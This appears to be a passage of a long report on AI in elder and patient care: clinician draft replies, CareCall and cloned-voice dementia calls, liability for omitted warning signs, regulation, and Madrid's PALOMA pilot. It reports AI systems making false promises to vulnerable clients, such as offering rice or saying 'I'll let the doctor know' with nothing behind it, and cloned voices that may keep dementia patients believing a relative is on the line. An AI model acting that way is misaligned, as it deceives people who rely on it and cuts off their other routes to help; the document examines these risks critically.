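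Doctors in real clinics have been much less accepting of drafts. Hu and colleagues' review includes a pilot in which staff used 12% of about 21,000 drafts, and another in which they used an average of 20%. These results are compatible with the simulation, in which the doctors had to review every draft. A doctor who discards most drafts may still skim the ones she keeps, and she will probably keep more as drafts improve.

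### Replies that ask no questions

To estimate how much work a draft saves, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. Recall, R, is the share of her own reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combined them into one score:

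F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best commercial model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an average score of 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret that score as a 26% reduction in editing. For a reply of ten sentences, these figures imply a draft of about 21. The clinician keeps four of them, deletes 17 and adds six of her own, which makes 23 changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing all ten sentences herself would take 31. But a clinician who starts without a draft has nothing to delete, so the draft may save her less than 26%, or nothing.

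Studies of working clinicians also suggest that AI drafts save a modest amount of time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found drafts cut response times by about 7%, or 20 seconds. Reviewing the drafts may offset some of that.

A good draft can still score low, because clinicians disagree about what to tell a patient. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. The best model's drafts matched a given clinician's reply about as closely as a colleague's reply did.

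The more worrying difference is in what the drafts contain. The researchers estimated how often replies included certain elements, using three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers:

| Share of replies with | Clinicians | AI, no guidance | AI, told which elements to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 13% |
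| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 79% |

The unguided models gave explanations and recommendations where a clinician would often have asked the patient a question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

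Asking the patient a question matters more when she has no other contact with the doctor. If the woman in the armchair had written only that her shoes had got tight, a draft reply might have explained that feet often swell with age and suggested putting them up. It would have been polite and accurate, but a doctor who approved it would have lost the chance to learn that she gets breathless lying flat, which the doctor might have noticed anyway in a clinic.

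*Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* also found that AI replies were respectful but often weak on follow-up questions and on recognising emotion. A prompt that listed the elements of a good reply raised the share of replies with questions about symptoms from 2% to 26%, so the problem looks fixable. The models in Seegmiller and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, and replies from newer ones may include more questions without prompting. None of the drafts went to patients, who could have telephoned the practice anyway.

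### An offer of rice

Some companies let the AI talk to patients directly. One is Hippocratic AI, whose chief executive, Munjal Shah, refuses to call its voice agents nurses, according to NEJM AI's *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*. This matters because a patient who believes she has told a nurse about her pain will expect the nurse to do something about it. Shah also recounts a hospice-related use in which the technology did not give families the emotional support they needed.

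CareCall offered to send rice to a resident who was short of cash, which shows how a direct conversation can commit a service to something it won't do. A language model trained on human conversation can generate an offer that a kind neighbour might make, even when there is no rice to send. NAVER's developers had met similar problems while building the system, which invited people without weekend plans to go hiking or to karaoke with it. Most clients would realise that a voice on the phone can't go hiking, but an offer of food is more believable because the call comes on behalf of the local authority, and many Korean municipalities do deliver meals to older people on low incomes.

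The client may then wait for the rice instead of asking someone else for help. The office may not know that she is waiting, because CareCall's dashboard rates what the client says about meals and other topics, and it was the software that made the promise. A worker who reads the transcript can find the promise but may not be able to keep it. In the 2022 Seoul pilot, the part-time workers who monitored the calls could not arrange lunch deliveries themselves and could only pass requests on to the municipality.

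Kim (2024), in *CLOVA CareCall research paper 1*, writes for NAVER that developers can't prevent every improper reply, because a language model works by probability. Such promises may be very rare with current models, but rare errors are hard to find. If one call in 10,000 contained a false promise, the agency that rings 1,000 clients a week would make one about every ten weeks. A supervisor who listened to 20 calls a week would take almost ten years, on average, to hear one. Software that searched every transcript for the system's promises would find far more, and could send each one to someone able to keep or withdraw it.

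An office that learns about the rice can deliver it, but "I'll let the doctor know" is a more dangerous promise. The woman in the armchair doesn't like to bother the doctor, so she would be relieved and have no reason to ring him herself. If her neighbour asked, she would say it was taken care of, so a false promise would also cut off her other way of getting help. A safer system would make this promise only after creating an alert that a named member of staff will see. It would then tell her when to expect a call and whom to ring if none came.

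### Calls in a relative's voice

People with early dementia sometimes ring a son or daughter many times a day, because they are anxious and don't remember the previous call. A.I.ways Call, an AI service, answers in the relative's place. It learns how the relative talks and what the two usually talk about, tells the patient that she is speaking with an AI, and sends the relative a summary afterwards, according to Branding in Asia's *‘A.I.ways Call’ Uses AI to Keep Dementia Patients Connected via Family Voices*. In research that the A.I.ways Call campaign cites, nearly a third of family carers had depressive symptoms related to repeated calls.

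According to the reported results of a pilot by the communication and media department of Ewha Womans University in Seoul, expressions of anxiety and distress fell by about 70%. Relatives felt less stress, and patients made more remarks such as "I feel reassured because you're here."

The advertising agency Daehong planned, launched and ran the service as a social impact campaign, with a neurologist at Bobath Memorial Hospital as a consultant. Neither Branding in Asia nor Campaign Asia reports the number of participants, the length of the pilot or any comparison group. Families may well have joined when the calls were at their worst, in which case some of the anxiety would have eased anyway. Any voice that patiently answered every call might also have had the same effect. Until the university publishes the pilot's design, the 70% figure justifies little more than running a proper trial.

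Companies elsewhere sell similar services. KindredMind's *AI Voice Companion for Dementia Families* offers to answer a relative's calls in the carer's cloned voice, "whether ten times a day or sixty", from 179 Canadian dollars a month.

*Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices* (Noufi and Ravi, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent called people aged 65 or over once a week for eight weeks, using the cloned voice of a relative or friend they had chosen. Of the 49 people who enrolled, 36 began the calls. All 36 stayed to the end and completed 284 of the 288 scheduled calls (98.6%).

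The participants' loneliness did not change significantly. The odds ratio on the question about isolation was 0.35, which points to an improvement, but the confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 1.07. The pilot is compatible with a large benefit or with none, and without a control group it could not have shown that the calls caused any change. The completion rate is good evidence that volunteers will take such calls, but weaker evidence of how much they wanted them, because the programme was paid. In the three weeks after it ended, eight of the 36 participants placed a total of ten calls on their own.

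Participants who complained tended to object to whose voice the agent used, not to its manner or memory. Calls in the voices of siblings and adult children went best, though only four people had a sibling's voice and the pattern could be due to chance. The participants lived in the community, and the pilot did not test dementia care.

Having an AI answer a patient's calls carries a risk that having it call her does not. When a woman with dementia rings her daughter, the call doesn't depend on the welfare office, the surgery or their software. If the AI answers, she loses that independent channel. She may ring ten times to ask when her daughter is coming and an eleventh time because she has fallen. The daughter would probably hear the difference at once, but if the AI answers, she has to rely on it to detect the difference and include it in the summary.

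### When the listener forgets

A.I.ways Call tells its users that they are talking to an AI, so it may seem that nobody deceives them. The argument that the service still deceives some of them has four steps:

1. A familiar voice gives the patient a reason to believe that her daughter is on the line.
2. The notice corrects that belief only for as long as she remembers it.
3. Some people with dementia will forget the notice during the call.
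4. From then on, the voice maintains a false belief that the family and the company could have foreseen.

If all four hold, the service deceives her even though every statement it makes about itself is true.

The first step is open to doubt, because cloned voices are imperfect. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of someone the listeners knew. Among 65 followers of two online creators, the voice brought the character's ratings closer to the real person's on only one trait, extraversion. Listeners often recognised the voice but remarked on differences from the original.

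That is some reassurance for healthy young adults like the participants, whose average age was about 28. But they also saw a stiff animated face to remind them that the speaker was artificial, which a phone call lacks. A frightened patient phoning her daughter is in an emotional situation and hears only a voice. Kuch and colleagues note earlier work in which familiar cloned voices remained persuasive under those conditions.

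The third step depends on the patient, and a service could test it by asking her during the call whom she is talking to. When she said "I feel reassured because you're here", she may have been polite to what she knew was a machine, or she may have thought her daughter was there. If she thought it was her daughter, one of the pilot's successes is also evidence that the notice had stopped working.

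Repeating the notice every few minutes would help her understand, but it might hurt her each time to learn again that her daughter isn't there. An unfamiliar voice avoids much of this problem because she can hear that it isn't her daughter without having to remember a warning. The founder of inTouch, a service that phones older people, built it to help look after his 88-year-old mother. He refused to imitate relatives' voices because "we thought this wouldn't be right", as quoted in ISPR's *I tested the AI that calls your elderly parents* (2025).

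Defenders of the cloned voice can accept all four steps and still think the comfort is worth it, since the patient's fear and relief are both real. Many carers already choose not to correct someone who believes her late husband is at work, because the correction would make her grieve again and she would soon forget it. The software also won't sound impatient on the sixteenth call since breakfast, as a daughter might.

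This is a strong argument for answering the calls kindly, but it doesn't yet justify the imitation. That depends on how much more comfort the daughter's voice gives than a warm, unfamiliar voice would. If the two calm patients equally well, there is no benefit in deceiving them. Neither pilot reports such a comparison. Noufi and Ravi recommend that a larger trial test the sound of the voice separately from the way the person talks. Adding a group that hears an unfamiliar voice would help settle the question.

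Comfort can also hide a problem. A patient may ring repeatedly because she is in pain, has run out of food or is afraid of someone in the house. If the system soothes her in her daughter's voice without finding out why she rang, she will make fewer anxious remarks, but the cause will remain. And if she finds out about the imitation, she may start to doubt her daughter's real calls.

The patient's consent would answer much of the objection. In the early stages, many people could hear a sample of the cloned voice, learn that they might one day mistake it for the real person, and say whether they would want it then. A daughter's consent can't replace this, because she has an interest in getting fewer calls. Even a patient who agreed might later find the voice frightening, so someone would have to watch her reactions and be ready to turn it off.

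Relatives might also call less once the AI is making the calls. Daehong says the service isn't meant to replace human care, and the summaries encourage relatives to ring back. The founder of inTouch still flew to see his mother every two weeks. But reading that a conversation was calm can also make a tired daughter feel that her own call can wait until tomorrow. The published results of the two pilots don't include how often relatives rang or visited before and after.

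The effect could be good or bad. A daughter who takes ten hurried calls a day might prefer to let the AI answer nine and give her mother half an hour on the tenth, which could be better for both of them. If the AI answers all ten, her mother loses contact with her. A family could guard against this by having one call a day always go through to the daughter, however the software assesses it. She could then ask about something from the morning's summary and find out whether her mother remembers it the same way, or at least whether she sounds well.

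## Who is responsible when the channel fails

Suppose a woman who lives alone is one of an agency's 1,000 clients, and she has no daughter who might hear on a daily call that she is short of breath. On a Tuesday, the agency's AI rings her, and she mentions that she gets breathless lying flat and can't get her shoes on. The AI leaves both remarks out of its summary and raises no alert. On Wednesday, a social worker reads the summary along with 39 others and marks it "no action". The woman doesn't ring her doctor because she thinks the agency now knows about her breathing. The following Monday, a neighbour finds her on the floor, struggling to breathe. She survives, but she spends five weeks in hospital with heart failure and can't go back to living alone.

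The agency bought the software from a vendor. A local council commissioned the service, which means that it chose the agency and pays for the calls. Suppose the four parties stood as follows:

| | What they knew | What they could have changed | What they owe the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social worker | The client sleeps in an armchair and has worn slippers since Monday | Whether to ring her or play the recording | Reasonable care in the time she had, and an honest account afterwards |
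| Agency | Nobody compares summaries with recordings | Reading time, sample checks, visits | A safe way of working, an explanation and compensation |
| Vendor | In its tests, summaries left out 4% of warning signs | The summariser, and what it told the agency | A warning about known faults, and a repair |
| Council | How many calls the agency completed | A contract that paid per call and required no visits | Evidence that the service finds people in trouble |

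The vendor knew about the fault but had never heard of this client, whose social worker didn't know about the fault. If 20 clients mention a warning sign each week and the system omits 4% of these signs, about 42 a year never reach the office.

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence that law students still learn. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

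B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. The social worker had an hour for 40 summaries, or 90 seconds each. At three minutes a call, playing the recordings would have taken her two hours. Across the agency it would take 50 hours a week, or about 62 hours for every missing sign that staff recovered. The vendor might have cut the omissions for all its customers within days, by making the software quote whatever clients say about their health. The agency could have found the problem by checking a few hundred calls before it relied on the summaries. On this test, the social worker has the best excuse of the three.

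To win compensation, the client would usually also have to show that earlier treatment would have spared her some of the harm. With heart failure it probably would have, but a defendant would contest that.

### The moral crumple zone

People would probably blame the social worker first. Her name is on the record, and once they know what happened, the armchair looks like an obvious clue. Elish (2019) calls this pattern a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

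One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They thought the system had too much water and shut off emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The social worker was in a similar position, since Summary A was her only source of information and it showed nothing wrong.

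Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots. The vendor's unpublished 4% resembles the sensor problem, except that Airbus was already acting on it.

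Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could only tell that something was wrong if patients complained of pain, and the press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the harm came to light slowly, so investigators had already found the software error by the time the public heard of the overdoses.

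The invented case falls somewhere between these. The Therac-25 misled its technicians with an error message indicating that it had not delivered the dose. Summary A also misled the social worker, but it contained a hint. If it had said only "She is sleeping well", the social worker would be much easier to defend, provided someone had kept the recording to show what the client really said.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how often it occurs. The article covers public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. The nearest human can also be at fault. Elish discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The case resembles a crumple zone because prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but federal investigators also found that she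 had been looking at her phone.

### Answering for a signature

The opposing view is that a professional who signs a record must answer for it. A hospital and physician coalition that includes the California Hospital Association argues that health care professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility" when they use AI. This benefits clients because a named person has to explain what happened and so has a reason to read the record carefully. The professional can also refuse to sign, while the client has no comparable power.

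But the social worker can only vouch for what she was able to check. After an automated call, her signature shows that she read the summary and made a reasonable decision about it. In this case, she should have to explain why she didn't call about the armchair, and the agency should have to explain why she had only 90 seconds to think about it. In Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), the social care lawyer James Arrowsmith similarly stresses the employer's role. He calls governance and training crucial because the serious risks lie in the few per cent that a mostly accurate tool gets wrong.

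Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, divides responsibility among health systems, which buy the tools and train staff; vendors, which should disclose the tools' limits; and regulators, which should set minimum standards. This division is sensible, but spreading responsibility too widely lets each party blame the others. A client needs one organisation that must compensate her first and can recover the money from the others later. In English and American law, this is usually the employer, which has to pay when an employee's negligence at work injures someone. The social worker may therefore never pay damages, but her professional regulator can still bar her from practising.

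On 30 September 2026, California's governor vetoed AB 2575. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the bill would have stopped AI developers and the organisations that use their products from arguing that their liability ended when a worker failed to override the system. It would also have barred employers from punishing workers solely for overriding the AI or relying on it (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The California Hospital Association objects in its *Bill Tracker* that a hospital could not have taken action against a worker even when a patient came to harm. Californian law already stops a defendant from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, so the vendor could not blame its software, but it could still try to blame the social worker.

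A right to override would have done little for the woman in the armchair, because Summary A contained no recommendation or false statement for the social worker to override.

### What the law would have done for her

Few current rules address information that is left out on its way from client to professional. Most regulate translation, disclosure to patients, or human review of AI output. Each would have applied only if it covered the agency's location and type of service.

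Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including discrimination against people with limited English. The ban also covers unintentional discrimination, according to the National Health Law Program (2024). The regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to someone's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical. For speech, the provider must offer a qualified interpreter. A child may interpret only temporarily in an emergency. An accompanying adult may do the same, or may interpret if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present.

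These language rules were still in the federal code in July 2026. The month before, the health department had announced that it would not enforce some parts of the regulation, but these were provisions on gender identity that a court had struck down, as LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports. *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a narrow exception, from a 2024 letter by the department, that allows the human review to happen afterwards in an emergency, as soon as practicable.

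The rule would not have helped the woman in the armchair, because she needed no translation. If she had spoken Vietnamese to an American clinic's AI, an interpreter might have reported her breathlessness. But a translator who reviewed only a translated Summary A would have found the translation accurate, even though the summary itself was bad.

California's AB 3030 applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. According to the text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), a phone call must begin and end with a notice that AI generated it, and the patient must get clear instructions for reaching a human. Nguyen treats the law as current in May 2026. If it had covered the agency's calls, the woman would have heard how to reach a person just after she mentioned her breathing. That might have helped a little, although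 someone who doesn't like to bother the doctor may not call a stranger either. The law does not regulate what the AI tells the clinician.

A message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed can go out without the notice or the contact instructions. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin warn that reviewers could end up approving messages without really checking them. The exemption depends on more reliable review than the doctors gave in the simulation with drafted replies, where they missed many errors.

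Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect in August 2025, lets therapists use AI to keep notes if they take "full responsibility" for it. They may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations, make treatment decisions on its own or "detect emotions or mental states". The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A welfare call about sleep and meals isn't therapy, so the Act would probably not have covered this case. For therapy clients, the Act removes the risk of an AI-only channel by banning one. It would also stop a therapist from using voice analysis to spot depression that a client doesn't mention.

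Two new California laws apply from January 2027 to AI that supports clinical decisions, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. One requires providers to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment. The other requires developers to disclose how they tested a system and what its limitations are, mainly to prevent bias. The second would have been more useful here, because the agency might have learned of the 4%. But the laws define these systems as ones that produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. An alert score clearly fits that definition, but a vendor could argue that a plain summary does not.

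The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that a human can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses that the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A client therefore could not count on them in late 2026. The listed uses include deciding who qualifies for essential public services and sorting emergency calls. A check-in call that only produces summaries may fall outside the list. Even if the duties had applied, a trained overseer who saw only Summary A would have had no more information than the social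 worker.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes some uses in health care, must manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep documents on both. They must also tell people in advance when a service uses generative AI. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. It is unclear whether a municipal check-in call counts as high-impact. If it did, the risk documents could have helped the woman's lawyer more than the supervision would have helped her.

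NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes tells organisations to assess clinical safety and data protection before they adopt a scribe, and expects clinicians to check its output. It covers software that documents a consultation, so it would not have applied to an automated call. One of the safety standards behind it would still have been the most useful of these rules, because it requires an organisation to log hazards and how it controls each one. An agency that had to log "summary omits a symptom" as a hazard would have had to state who was checking for such omissions, and would have found that nobody was.

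### Rulings on neighbouring cases

No well-known ruling concerns a client harmed because an AI summary left something out. The nearest regulatory action is the Texas attorney general's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures. Because the case concerned advertising and invented content, a vendor could satisfy the settlement's terms by reporting an accurate hallucination rate without measuring omissions.

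In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling binds no other court, but its reasoning would help a client whom an AI had falsely told "I'll let the doctor know". It would help the woman in the armchair less, because the AI told her nothing false.

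### Does an organisation know what only its AI was told?

Some duties begin when a professional learns something. In California, doctors and social workers must report child abuse they know of or reasonably suspect. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens, if they recognise the danger or, by professional standards, should recognise it. English councils must make enquiries when they have reasonable cause to suspect that an adult with care needs is at risk of abuse and can't protect themselves.

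Suppose a client tells the AI that her son hits her, and its summary for the social worker reads "Her son visits often." The social worker neither knows about the abuse nor suspects it. The law usually treats what an employee learns at work as known to the employer, but software isn't an employee. When trading programs made a disputed deal in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. On that approach, nobody at the agency knew about the abuse. The ruling concerned contracts made by programs that followed fixed rules, so another court could well treat a language model that collects disclosures differently.

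A client's message that the AI system receives but no staff member reads may be best compared to an unopened letter. An office that invites people to write to it can't easily excuse itself by not opening its post. If the law counted only what staff had read, an agency could avoid duties by having them read less. The client also believes she has told the office, and may never find the courage to repeat what she said.

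On the other hand, holding an agency responsible from the moment a client speaks would be harsh when it receives 50 hours of calls a week. The agency might respond by deleting its recordings or instructing the AI to avoid the subject. A "should have known" standard, like the one in *Tarasoff*, avoids both extremes. Software can search every transcript for mentions of violence within minutes, so an agency that hasn't looked by the next day has a weak excuse. If there is time, a member of staff should then play the recording before acting, because a transcription error may have produced a threat that nobody made.

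### Consent when the alternative is nothing

The agency might argue that the woman agreed to AI calls. Suppose she signed a form, and clients who didn't sign got no calls. Her signature shows that she preferred AI calls to none, but not that she accepted a 4% chance that the office would never hear about a warning sign, because nobody had told her about that risk. Agreeing to a service also doesn't normally release the provider from running it with reasonable care.

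Under the Illinois Act, a therapist who wants AI to record or transcribe a session needs the client's consent, which must be informed, voluntary, specific and in writing. The client can withdraw it, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. But the Act doesn't specify what a therapist must offer a client who refuses. EU data protection law goes further, because consent doesn't count as free if a person can't refuse without detriment. Public bodies, though, can often process data without consent, on another legal basis.

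The American rule on relatives who interpret suggests a better procedure. A patient who wants a relative to interpret must ask for this in private, through a qualified interpreter and without the relative present. An agency could likewise have a person ask the client about AI calls, with the AI switched off, and explain what the software might miss. The agency would also need an alternative for clients who refuse. If 50 of the 1,000 clients refused, staff could call each of them for ten minutes a week in a little over eight hours a week.

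### Records that can reconstruct a failure

To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need:

- the recording and the transcript;
- the summary as the software first wrote it, with any later edits;
- the model version, its instructions and the alert threshold;
- the time at which staff opened the summary, and what they did next;
- the workload, the vendor's test results and the council's contract.

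The evidence could be gone before anyone investigates. The woman leaves hospital 41 days after the call. If the vendor deletes recordings after 30 days, as some AI scribes do, and nobody keeps the transcript, she can no longer prove that she mentioned her breathing. The only surviving record is Summary A, with the social worker's name and the words "no action". An investigation could then blame the social worker, as operators were blamed at Three Mile Island, instead of tracing the failure to the system, as happened with the Therac-25.

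An investigator with the recording and the old version of the model could generate the summary again. One attempt would prove little, because the model's output varies and that attempt might produce Summary B. A hundred attempts would be more informative. If three of them left out the breathlessness, the client was unlucky, but if 80 did, the vendor should have found the fault in testing.

Access logs also need careful reading. They might show that the social worker had the summary open for 70 seconds, which looks careless, but they wouldn't show that her manager had allotted an hour for 40 summaries. The file should therefore include the workload and the contract.

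Keeping every recording for years would expose clients' most private remarks to theft and misuse. An agency could instead delete most recordings on schedule and hold those of any client who may have come to harm, without waiting for a complaint. The woman was in hospital when the AI rang again on the second Tuesday, so the unanswered call could have triggered a hold on the recording, which was then a week old.

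## An AI channel or none, and how to keep a second route open

The woman in the armchair might have been no better off without the AI. Its summary left out her breathlessness, but if nobody had called her, nobody would have heard about it at all. Many older people are in that position. Home-visiting services from South Korea's public health centres reach only 8.3% of older people, according to Seoul National University's *초고령사회 AI4AIP 생태계 구축* (2026), a symposium summary. It also reports that one speaker expected a shortage of about 110,000 care workers by 2028. Saavedra (2025), who directs Madrid's services for older people, cites an OECD estimate that long-term care needs 32% more workers within a decade. ICT&health thinks the Netherlands would need 63,000 workers for daily human calls. Employing them would cost almost 9% of what the country spends on long-term care.

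An AI channel can still be worse than nothing if it stops people from seeking help themselves. Suppose six of the agency's 20 clients in trouble would ring a doctor unprompted, but anyone who has talked to the AI leaves the matter to the office. Six people would get help without the AI, compared with 18 with it. Even on this pessimistic assumption, the AI does more good than harm if its sensitivity exceeds the share of clients who would have sought help anyway. The case for it is therefore strongest for isolated people who don't like to bother anyone. It is much weaker for crushing chest pain, because most people would ring an ambulance if they didn't think the office was already dealing with it.

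### Madrid's PALOMA calls

Madrid City Council tried automated calls in 2024 on people over 75 who lived alone according to the municipal register. The system, PALOMA, introduced itself as an AI and asked a few scripted questions. European Social Network's *Using natural language AI to detect loneliness in older people* (2024) lists four, including "Do you usually feel alone?" and "Do you have someone to help you if you need it?" It then offered a call from a member of the council's staff. Saavedra Ibarrondo's *Proyecto “Paloma”*, a slide presentation by the same Madrid director, gives the numbers at each step:

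| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| People PALOMA rang | 5,163 |
| People it reached | 2,937 |
| Conversations completed | 2,071 |
| People who asked for follow-up | 646 |
| People staff then tried to contact | 625 |
| People staff reached | 478 |
| Home visits | 383 |

The other 21 people who asked for follow-up were already in the city's programme for lonely older people, so staff did not need to contact them. Almost everyone who wanted help was new to that programme. Staff found that 84% of the people they visited at home felt lonely. OECD's *PALOMA* (2026) gives a lower figure for people who accepted a visit, 236, and reports that the system identified 44 clear high-risk cases.

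A small team of callers with the municipal register might have done as well as PALOMA. The council could not have done the work by hand, according to *PALOMA*, slides from Telefónica, the company that designed the pilot, but that is hard to accept. The system spent 113 hours on the phone, which is about 23 days' work for someone who talks for five hours a day, plus the time to dial numbers that nobody answers. The home visits probably took longer than the calls. The city's telecare service was also in touch with many older people already, making about four million follow-up calls and 225,077 home visits in 2024, according to Madrid City Council's *Carta de Servicios 2025* (2025). PALOMA's advantage was that it worked from the register, so it could ring people who had never asked for anything.

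The pilot is good evidence that an AI can find lonely people for staff to visit, but weak evidence about an AI as the only channel, since each person got one call and those who wanted more then dealt with a human. It also can't show how the 2,226 people PALOMA never reached were doing, or the 866 who didn't finish the conversation.

### Do the conversations help?

Jang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, tested something closer to continuous contact. For six months, 100 frail or nearly frail people in Pyeongchang, a rural Korean county, had a smart speaker that asked them simple questions every day. An AI also rang them five times to assess their health. Their average depression score fell from 5.7 to 4.0 on a 27-point scale, and their anxiety score from 3.0 to 2.2 on a 21-point scale. The burden on their caregivers,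 mostly relatives, hardly changed, going from 17.1 to 16.2 on an 88-point scale.

Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the technology, because the study had no control group. Staff visited each home to install the speaker, and nurses assessed everyone in person. The participants were also easier to reach than many vulnerable clients. Of the 556 people who met the criteria for frailty and living situation, the researchers excluded 128 for poor hearing and 59 for cognitive impairment, and another 250 refused.

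Reviews of talking robots and similar systems reach different conclusions about loneliness, depending on the kind of study they include. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) compared people before and after they used such a system and found a mild to moderate improvement. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials, eight of them with 611 participants. It found a small reduction in depression but no significant reduction in loneliness, which only three of the trials measured.

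The null result on loneliness does not show that these systems fail. The estimate was a reduction of 0.67 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large harm. The trials mostly tested robots and memory exercises, and none tested a telephone service like CareCall.

A Japanese trial of a small talking robot found a clearer benefit. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone to have the robot for four weeks or to go without. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it, on a scale from 20 to 80. Trained human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the robot's replies. A current language model could probably write equally kind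 replies, but the participants might have valued them less if they had known that nobody had read their messages.

The trial closest to the Korean check-in calls has finished but has no published results. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025) is the ISRCTN registry entry for this Seoul National University trial, which enrolled 400 older people and was due to end in March 2026. The entry contains no results, and an earlier version gives March 2027 as the intended publication date. The trial excluded people with communication difficulties. Both groups kept their human care, so even a good result would not show that the calls can replace any of it.

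Loneliness may also be the wrong outcome to judge these services by. ICT&health cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which loneliness was associated with a 14% higher risk of death, and social isolation with a 35% higher risk. A weekly call could make a woman feel less lonely without her seeing any more people. None of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a validated measure of isolation. The loneliness trials also don't test whether welfare calls find people in trouble, which is their main purpose.

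CareCall's own developer, NAVER, published figures on that in *CareCall Social Value Measurement* (2026), by researchers at Yonsei University. The report found that solitary deaths rose 44.2% less in regions that adopted the service than in regions that didn't. The comparison covers two provinces in each group. The researchers also found 9.2% fewer emergency visits among everyone over 60 in districts with CareCall. The service had about 40,000 clients in late 2025, in a country with more than ten million older people, so it is far too small to have caused such a drop. The districts probably differed in other ways.

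### When the calls replace the visits

The strongest reply to the case for AI is that the AI can help create the choice between an AI and nothing. Once the calls are running, a council that needs to save money may come to see the visits as duplication.

The agency could take this view from its figures, because its volunteer adds only one client a week to the 18 the AI finds. But if a software update cut the AI's sensitivity to 50%, her visits would add five clients a week. An agency that had cancelled the visits would see only a fall in alerts, which it would take as good news.

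There is little direct evidence that this has happened. The Yonsei researchers surveyed institutions that use CareCall and counted fewer visits as one of its benefits. They valued the staff time saved on visits at about 13.4 million won (roughly $10,000), which is about 750 hours across all responding institutions at the hourly rate they used for phone work. This was a net figure, and they mention that some efficiency items were small or negative, so visits may have increased in some places. The survey does not show who lost visits or what happened to them. For example, an office may have dropped a routine trip to a healthy man and spent the time on someone who needed it.

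The plans for these services point towards more contact by machine. Jang and colleagues designed their service to depend less on human staff. Madrid plans for PALOMA 2.0 to make 100,000 calls, call lonely people again, and automatically refer serious cases to a specialist service. Telefónica promises not to replace human care, but also imagines a "digital relationship" that cares and listens. A lonely person whose case isn't serious might then hear regularly from PALOMA and from nobody else.

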